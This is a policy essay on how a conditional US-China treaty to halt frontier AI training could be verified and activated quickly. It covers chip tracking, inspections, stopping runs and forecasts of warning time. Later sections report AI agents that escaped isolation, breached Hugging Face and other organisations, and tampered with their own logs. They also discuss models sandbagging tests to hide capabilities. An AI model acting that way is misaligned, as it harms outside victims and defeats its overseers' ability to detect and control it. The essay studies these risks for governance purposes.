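American law does not yet require owners to report where their AI chips are. The closest proposal is the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in early December it had not yet passed this one.

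The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. Officials could choose among several methods, including audits, company declarations and signals sent to the chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so owners could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound and applies equally to a halt treaty.

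The signal method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could carry out the rules. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. That makes the low rating from Barnett and colleagues look somewhat dated for catching smugglers, but it is still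 reasonable for a treaty, where the owner might be a government with the skill to tamper with the chip.

The Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, would supply only part of a register. It covers exported chips, so it would not cover those in data centres in Texas or Virginia, or those that Chinese companies make for themselves. Because its purpose is to keep American chips out of China, Beijing would be unlikely to accept its records as neutral evidence. A halt treaty would need a register that both governments had agreed to and could check.

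Other measures would help enforcement. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). Nvidia has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The same article describes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' rental of computing power in other countries. The bill would be a step towards reporting by cloud providers, though again only for foreign customers.

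### What cloud companies could report

Cloud companies rent out computing power, so a developer could train a large model without owning a chip. Providers already count chip hours for billing, so a reporting rule could be useful without requiring them to look at their customers' work. At the draft's assumed speed, 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 hours of one H100's time, and 10²⁴ takes about 280,000. Providers could report any customer who passed 2,800 hours in a month, and the agency could then ask what the customer was doing.

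Many of those customers would be running finished models for the public, which the draft allows, so the agency would have to sort through many harmless reports. Developers could also divide a run among several providers, so one national office would need to receive all the reports and have the legal power to demand customers' names. Without that power, a provider might refuse, citing confidentiality promises in its contracts.

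### Inspectors and the 24-hour rule

Under MIRI's draft, a state must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. During that time, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The searches matter most for small clusters, because a crew could load a hundred H100s (about thirteen servers) onto a truck in an afternoon but could not move a building full of chips in a day.

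The 24 hours start only when the Executive Council calls for the inspection. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council objects. The draft would also limit each country to 20 challenge inspections a year and require the inspected state to approve the inspectors, although the technical body would keep lists of people states had already approved.

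Disputes would take longer, because a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the Council waited for the explanation, inspectors might arrive six or more days after the complaint, and a developer with 10,000 chips could complete a banned run in little more than a day.

For these reasons the draft relies more on permanent monitoring of declared sites than on challenge inspections. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP began. The draft also says inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any large cluster within 12 hours. Permanent monitoring has good precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help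 of about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

The veto over inspections is harder to fix. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to run their own intelligence operations too, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. That would help each government detect cheating, but it would not get inspectors into any site. If the halt is to be dormant, negotiators could require a few inspections a year that neither country can veto. Inspectors would then have practised entering sites in both countries before the trigger is reached.

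### Stopping and sealing a run

Developers paused some of their own training several times in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, for two weeks, according to Axios. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar pause of several weeks, covering the company's riskier training environments. In September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around limits on its internet access. The company stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

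These cases suggest that stopping a run is not technically hard for a company that wants to. They also show that a leading developer can tolerate a short pause, at least when it expects to resume.

The companies' voluntary pauses provide much less evidence about how a state order would work. The companies chose what to stop and when to start again, and their lawyers had no order to challenge. Existing AI laws give officials no express power to issue one. The public also had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts, since no inspectorate was responsible for confirming that the machines were idle. A treaty halt would cover companies that thought their own models were safe, and it could last for years.

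After officials stop a training run, they also need to seal the machines and any saved copies of the model. Developers save these copies during training to recover from faults, and anybody with the latest one and enough chips could continue the run elsewhere, even in another country. MIRI's draft would let the technical body demand copies of the model and treat broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval.

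An agency could rehearse all this on a government laboratory's run. It would learn who has the authority to cut off a job, how to preserve the logs, and how long the data centre takes to comply. The rehearsal should include a model that is already in use, because the danger might come from such a model. Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down an AI system confined to data centres is fairly straightforward, but that nobody knows whether it is feasible once copies have spread to many personal computers.

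### Confirming that the other side has stopped

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they are much less useful for determining what its chips are doing. A site that trains a new model can look the same from above as one that answers customers' questions. If a halt allowed companies to keep running existing models, governments could not confirm compliance by satellite alone.

Scher describes three ways to tell training from ordinary use, and he calls all of them early-stage research. Chips could report their own work, but present chips are not secure enough to trust against a government that owns them. Inspectors could re-run a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, since training requires the groups to exchange large amounts of data and ordinary use does not. The last method is the easiest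 to imagine using in an emergency, because technicians could replace fast cables with slow ones.

Secure on-chip controls would be more convenient because governments could check compliance remotely. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop these controls, and think owners could then adapt existing chips in another one or two years if somebody was already tracking the chips. A government that waited for the trigger before funding this research would not have the controls in time.

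If no method gives enough confidence, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to verify that they stay off. This is the simplest check, and satellites can help because an idle site gives off little heat. It is also the most disruptive, since every service that relied on those chips would stop. Governments that have not prepared would have to choose between a halt they cannot verify and a shutdown of AI services, and many would probably do neither.

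### Inspectorates that existed before their treaties

Governments have built inspection systems before the treaties that required them took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and its signatories set up a preparatory commission in The Hague the following month. The negotiators had set a minimum wait of two years before entry into force. The commission used the time to draft inspection procedures, choose equipment and train inspectors. When the convention took effect in April 1997, the new organisation could send out its first teams within weeks. The United States was less ready, because Congress had not yet passed the law to implement the convention.

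The test ban is a more striking case, because the treaty is still not in force. Its preparatory commission has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations monitor the ground and sea for shock waves, and the air for low-frequency sound and radioactive particles and gases. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Two weeks after the first test, a station in Yellowknife, Canada, picked up traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear.

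After the 2009 test, the stations found no such gas. Seismic data left little doubt about what had happened. Inspectors on the ground could have settled the matter, but nobody had the right to send them because the treaty is not in force. Preparation therefore works well for equipment and staff, but much less well for access to another country's territory. A halt treaty that was already in force, with only the halt itself dormant, would avoid this problem.

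MIRI's staged plan begins with preparation too. In the first stage, the United States and China would track chips and start researching verification. In the second, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres, and give each other advance notice of major training runs. In the third, they would test ways to verify how chips are used while negotiating the limits. Scher and colleagues present this as one hypothetical path. Its early stages rely on voluntary cooperation, so a government could drop them whenever relations soured. A conditional AI safety treaty could make the same steps binding from the start.

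### Cost and secrecy

Monitoring is expensive for governments that gain little from it. MIRI accepts that the costs would burden small countries most, because they have smaller economies and less intelligence capacity, and that this could discourage them from joining. It expects the United States, China and other large economies to do most of the early work and subsidise poorer members. Its draft would also have Executive Council members fund the regular budget. This seems workable, because most AI chips are in relatively few places. The budget for inspectors would be tiny compared with what developers spend on data centres. The larger cost would be the lost value of work the chips could no longer do, which arises only after the trigger.

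Secrecy is a more serious objection. Before approving a run above 10²² FLOP, the draft's technical body could examine the training code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors could not remove storage devices or data, but they could remember what they saw. Armed forces would be even less willing than developers to let foreign officials into their data centres.

Arms control partly shows how inspectors could monitor sites they cannot enter. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors kept permanent watch outside a former missile factory in each other's country for up to thirteen years. They could weigh vehicles that left and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go inside. Inspectors could similarly measure a military data centre's electricity, heat and network traffic from outside. The draft allows for more automated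 checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might think such exceptions unfair.

How much secrecy a country must give up depends on what the halt permits. Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off while learning almost nothing about the owner's work, but they need to know a good deal about it to confirm that the chips run only approved models. A dormant treaty could therefore let owners choose at activation between opening their systems to inspection and shutting them down.

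### Distributed training and progress without large runs

A developer could try to avoid inspection by spreading a run over many small sites. Ten groups of 16 chips in different cities, working together with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days. The draft's definition would treat them as a single cluster, so the arrangement would be illegal, but each site would look like a permitted one. Slow connections between sites now make such runs inefficient, but Scher acknowledges that limits on bandwidth might stop working if developers get better at distributed training.

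The draft would ban research into distributed training for this reason. Under a dormant halt, that research would normally stay legal, and companies have commercial reasons to pursue it. By the time of the trigger, the smallest cluster worth monitoring might be well below 16 chips. States could make the research ban take effect at once, but that would give up much of what makes a dormant treaty easy to sign.

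Developers could also improve AI without a large training run by finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold. They would restrict research on general AI methods and check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such checks conceivable. But a few people with ordinary computers can do important work, and Scher calls the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

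Companies might also continue research during a halt by using existing models, where that is still permitted. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that running the models of the time would not advance research towards superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A dormant halt cannot rely on that assumption, because it would be triggered only when some model had become dangerous. By then, a company might be able to make progress by putting thousands of copies of an existing model to work on research. Inspectors would have to monitor how companies used their models, and the drafters do not know how difficult that would be.

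## Warning time compared with activation delay

If a company can put thousands of copies of a model to work on AI research, better models may arrive faster than governments can respond. Anthropic has written that self-improving systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared", as quoted by Der Spiegel (2026). For a dormant halt to work, governments have to notice the evidence, decide that it meets the trigger, make the halt binding on developers and stop the machines, all before the warning time runs out:

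detection + decision + legal activation + physical stop < warning time

Early ratification shortens legal activation, but it shortens the other steps only if governments use the time to train inspectors and rehearse the decision. Warning time starts when the evidence first exists, even if only in a company's logs, so slow detection uses up some of it before governments know it has started.

### How much warning there might be

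Most forecasts estimate something slightly different from warning time, such as how fast AI would improve once AI systems did the research themselves. This is a reasonable substitute because automated research is the most likely route to a system people cannot control and is something governments could look for.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit estimate. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate AI R&D. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

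They start from the moment when AI systems can do all the research. Better software then supplies more automated researchers, who improve the software further, but new ideas also become harder to find. In their model, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ measures how much extra research effort adds and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. The averages from historical data on three areas of AI research are 1.40 and 1.01, a difference of 0.39, so each doubling of A takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before (2^−0.39 ≈ 0.76). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

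4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times faster than today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the speed-up comes late. Fewer than four of the nine doublings happen in the first year, and the ninth takes only about two weeks. A government that spent the first year ratifying a treaty would see fairly modest acceleration and then have about five months left.

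The historical data are too weak to establish that an explosion would happen. In two of the three research areas, the 90 per cent interval for λ ÷ β extends below 1, and a value below 1 would mean that progress fades. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, which may make software research look more productive than it was. Shortages of computing power or data could also slow the process. But the data mostly leave out improvements made after pre-training, so the true figure could be higher.

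Taken literally, the formula above fits infinitely many doublings into less than 19 months. Ord (2026) doubts this extreme version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He shows that such runaway growth requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Generation time is how long it takes to build a model and use it to improve the next. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, though developers can also improve a finished model without a new run. If generations kept taking that long, a halt that took effect within a month would interrupt the first or second. But Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without running away, so his result does not guarantee a long warning.

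Scher and colleagues give a vaguer estimate. They think that once AI systems automate AI research, those systems may produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years", and they cite median forecasts that place this automation between 2028 and 2033.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts, uses an earlier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that its developer would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026 the group judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028.

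Kokotajlo also uses a simpler calculation. He thinks that AI already makes engineers at leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months. If an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The period after the automated coder matters more for a halt. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments slow development, puts superintelligence in 2030 if the United States and China do nothing. Given the dates above, that leaves very roughly two or three years. The group now considers very fast takeoffs less likely, because a developer must train a new model to benefit from better software. However, Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, adjusts a quarter of his simulations so that the step from automated coding to AI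 that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks takes at least six months, which implies that the model sometimes produces shorter gaps. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress, so pauses like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 would add time.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude that the feedback loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. For the loop to sustain itself, they calculate, AI research would have to become at least 15 per cent more productive for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9 per cent. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

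They also describe two ways the warning could mislead governments. AI might speed up one part of the work and produce a burst of progress, which then stalls on the parts AI cannot help with. Or AI might improve quickly at AI research but more slowly at other work. In that case, a government watching employment or economic growth for signs of an explosion would see little before the most dangerous period.

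Sceptics expect far more time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. Under the panel's demanding definition, the AI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues partly agree, noting that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

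If the dangerous system appears in 2050, governments have plenty of time to ratify, but the final stage could still give only a few months' warning. The sceptics' dates therefore make it less urgent to finish ratification in the next few years, but they give little reason to think that a halt could take effect slowly.

### What a delay allows developers to do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's task horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Chan and colleagues report that horizons at first doubled about every seven months, and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. During a delay, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(delay ÷ doubling time), as the table shows for delays from earlier treaties.

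| Delay | Example | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 days | Test ban of 1963, signature to entry into force | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| 184 days | Chernobyl notification treaty, accident to entry into force | 2.9× | 1.8× |
| 20 months | EU and the AI convention, signature to ratification | 32× | 7× |
| 31 months | High Seas Treaty, adoption to entry into force | 215× | 22× |
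| 36 months | Assumed three-year lag | 512× | 35× |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A 512-fold increase from 16 hours would bring it to about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. A 35-fold increase would bring it to about 14 weeks of full-time work.

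These figures describe a trend that may not last. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point is also uncertain. Horizons also don't measure risk. A model that can finish tasks 500 times as long is not 500 times as dangerous, and a model with a modest horizon could do serious harm if it had access to sensitive systems. The table is more useful for comparing delays than for predicting what models will be able to do.

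The training that developers could do during a delay is easier to calculate:

training = chips × FLOP per second × share of time in use × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and busy 40 per cent of the time, would complete this much in 30 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 100 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. Under their draft's assumption of faster, lower-precision arithmetic, the total would be about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even on the cautious figure, the cluster does 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so each day of delay allows enough computation for more than three runs at the ban level.

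A cluster of constant size would do about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP over three years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the cluster grew at that rate, it would do nearly ten times as much over the same period.

### How long detection took in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Each was supposed to work in isolation, but according to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

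The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their independent investigation on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began.

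Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The company may have spent some of that time investigating, but an outside inspector would have learned nothing until the disclosure.

Both cases had outside victims. A model that deceived its developers inside the company's own network might have none, in which case nobody outside the company would raise the alarm. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their most capable systems internally first, which means much of AI research could become automated without outsiders noticing. They say governments should consider requiring companies to report both incidents involving internal systems and measures of how much research AI does.

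A duty to report within one day, supported by logs that the developer could not alter, would be one of the easiest ways to increase usable warning time. The cluster above would do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in nine days, and this rule would recover most of that time. The duty could take effect as soon as a treaty was in force, or under domestic law without one.

### Two timelines

The table uses cases from earlier sections to compare how governments would respond to the same evidence if they had ratified a halt and passed their domestic laws, and if they had done neither. It gives two timelines for the unprepared governments, one at the pace governments managed after Chernobyl and one at an ordinary pace.

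| Step | Ratified early, laws in place | Not ratified, crisis pace | Not ratified, ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the evidence | 9 days (Hugging Face attack) | 9 days | 9 days |
| Decide that it justifies a halt | 21 days (NATO's full invocation in 2001) | Included in the next step | Not counted |
| Bring a treaty into force | Already done | 184 days (Chernobyl) | 943 days (High Seas Treaty) |
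| Give officials domestic power | 2 days (Swiss sanctions updates) | Assumed to happen alongside the treaty | 546 days (US chemical weapons law) |
| Stop the machines | 7 days (a guess) | 7 days | 7 days |
| Total | 39 days | 200 days | 1,505 days, or about 4 years |

The prepared governments would finish within six weeks. The others would need either six to seven months or about four years. On Chan and colleagues' estimate of 17 months after full automation, the first two timelines fit and the third is far too long. If horizons double every four months, they would grow about 1.3-fold during the first timeline, threefold during the second and more than 5,000-fold during the third.

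The crisis timeline is optimistic, because a training halt would require far more of two rivals than the Chernobyl convention required of its members. The ordinary timeline starts from a finished treaty text, so it leaves out negotiation. Neither timeline includes the years governments might need to build reliable ways of checking each other's chips.

The prepared timeline depends heavily on how long the decision takes. Three weeks is realistic if the evidence is as clear as it was after the attacks of September 2001, but the European governments waited more than six years to restore sanctions on Iran. If a treaty body took six months to decide, the prepared governments would need about 200 days, the same as unprepared governments moving at crisis pace, so ratifying early would have saved them no time.

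The time that ratification saves is much less useful without a fast decision rule. Chan and colleagues suggest running war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and agreeing beforehand with developers and data centre operators on options for pausing particular research workloads. Because progress would outrun normal policymaking, they want governments to make preparations in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. A dormant halt works on the same principle.

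### If the warning turns out to be long

One objection is that early ratification may be unnecessary. If governments have ten years' warning, they can wait for the evidence, ratify without rushing and avoid accepting a duty that later proves badly designed.

In a simple model, the warning time has a median of m months and the same chance of ending each month, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it outlasts a delay of D months is then 0.5^(D/m). The table gives this chance for the three totals above.

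| Median warning | Ratified early (39 days) | Crisis pace (200 days) | Ordinary pace (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 22% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 year | 93% | 68% | 6% |
| 3 years | 98% | 88% | 39% |
| 10 years | 99% | 96% | 75% |

The objection is partly right. If the median warning time is ten years, early ratification adds only three percentage points to the success rate governments could achieve at crisis pace. It adds 25 points if the median is one year and 52 if it is three months. If the median were a week, even the prepared governments would succeed only about 2 per cent of the time. Early ratification helps most if the warning lasts between a few months and a few years, which is roughly the range that MIRI and the AI Futures Project expect.

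The assumption that the warning period has an equal chance of ending in any month is convenient but probably wrong. If progress accelerates as Chan and colleagues describe, the danger grows over time, and a slow response is worse than the table shows. The table also leaves out a drawback of ratifying early, because a dormant halt's FLOP limit and domestic laws go out of date. Governments that expected a ten-year warning could reasonably start with the reporting duties and domestic powers and leave the halt until later.

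### If a crisis would speed up ratification anyway

Governments might ratify quickly after a shock, as they did after Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis, though both shocks came from something everybody could see.

The Hugging Face attack was a small test of this. By the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, 131 days after the attack began, their governments had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but not on any limits to training. After Chernobyl, governments finished drafting a convention in well under 131 days. The comparison is a little unfair, since the attack killed nobody and stayed inside computer networks. But evidence that loss of control is approaching may look much more like the attack than like a burning reactor.

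A larger AI disaster would probably move governments faster, but it might also come too late for a halt to help. Governments can choose how early they ratify, but they cannot control whether a shock bad enough to change minds arrives in time.

Governments that trust their ability to act quickly in a crisis could finish a treaty text without ratifying it, and pass domestic laws that let officials stop a run. This would be less demanding than ratifying in advance, and it would remove the negotiation and the 546 days in the table from the delay. But the United States and China would still have to exchange ratifications during the crisis, when each would be tempted to demand something in return.

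### If the trigger never fires

The most serious objection is that the finding needed to activate a ratified halt may never be made, because models hide what they can do or because experts disagree about the evidence. The halt would then stay dormant throughout the warning period.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter their own transcripts, so concealment is no longer a purely theoretical worry. Chan and colleagues also report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. If a model deliberately did badly on a test, its evaluators would have nothing to report. Evaluators can look for signs of this, but if they miss them, a treaty whose trigger depends on test results could fail to activate.

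Disagreement already affects the simplest measurements. Estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers include:

- 4×, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, up from 1.25× seven months earlier
- 2×, Kokotajlo's own estimate for engineers at leading companies
- 1.04× to 1.2×, from a METR study that METR thinks came out too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part

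The AI Futures Project, which compiled these figures, suspects that the Anthropic staff overestimate the speed-up. Of the three estimates, only the survey's would have met a treaty trigger set at a threefold speed-up. Developers would cite the METR study, and governments worried about the danger would cite the survey.

Negotiators could use a trigger that depends less on judgement, such as the share of AI research that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from 1 to 26 per cent in its own work between March and August 2026. A rise that fast suggests that governments would have to choose the threshold soon. But Anthropic measures its own share, other developers may count differently, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet defined precisely when an intelligence explosion begins.

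If a developer refused inspectors access, altered its logs or missed a reporting deadline, the treaty could also treat that as a finding against its models. This would make hiding evidence less useful, and nobody would have to prove danger. But the rule could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow research at every company except a favoured one, and a rival state could do much the same with complaints about missing paperwork. The rule should therefore cover a short list of clear breaches and stop only the developer responsible.

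A rule of this kind would work against companies that conceal evidence, but not against a model that deceived honest evaluators, because every report would arrive on time and show nothing wrong. No version of the conditional treaty would then stop training, however early states had ratified it. A fixed limit like MIRI's would still apply, since it does not depend on anyone finding a danger.
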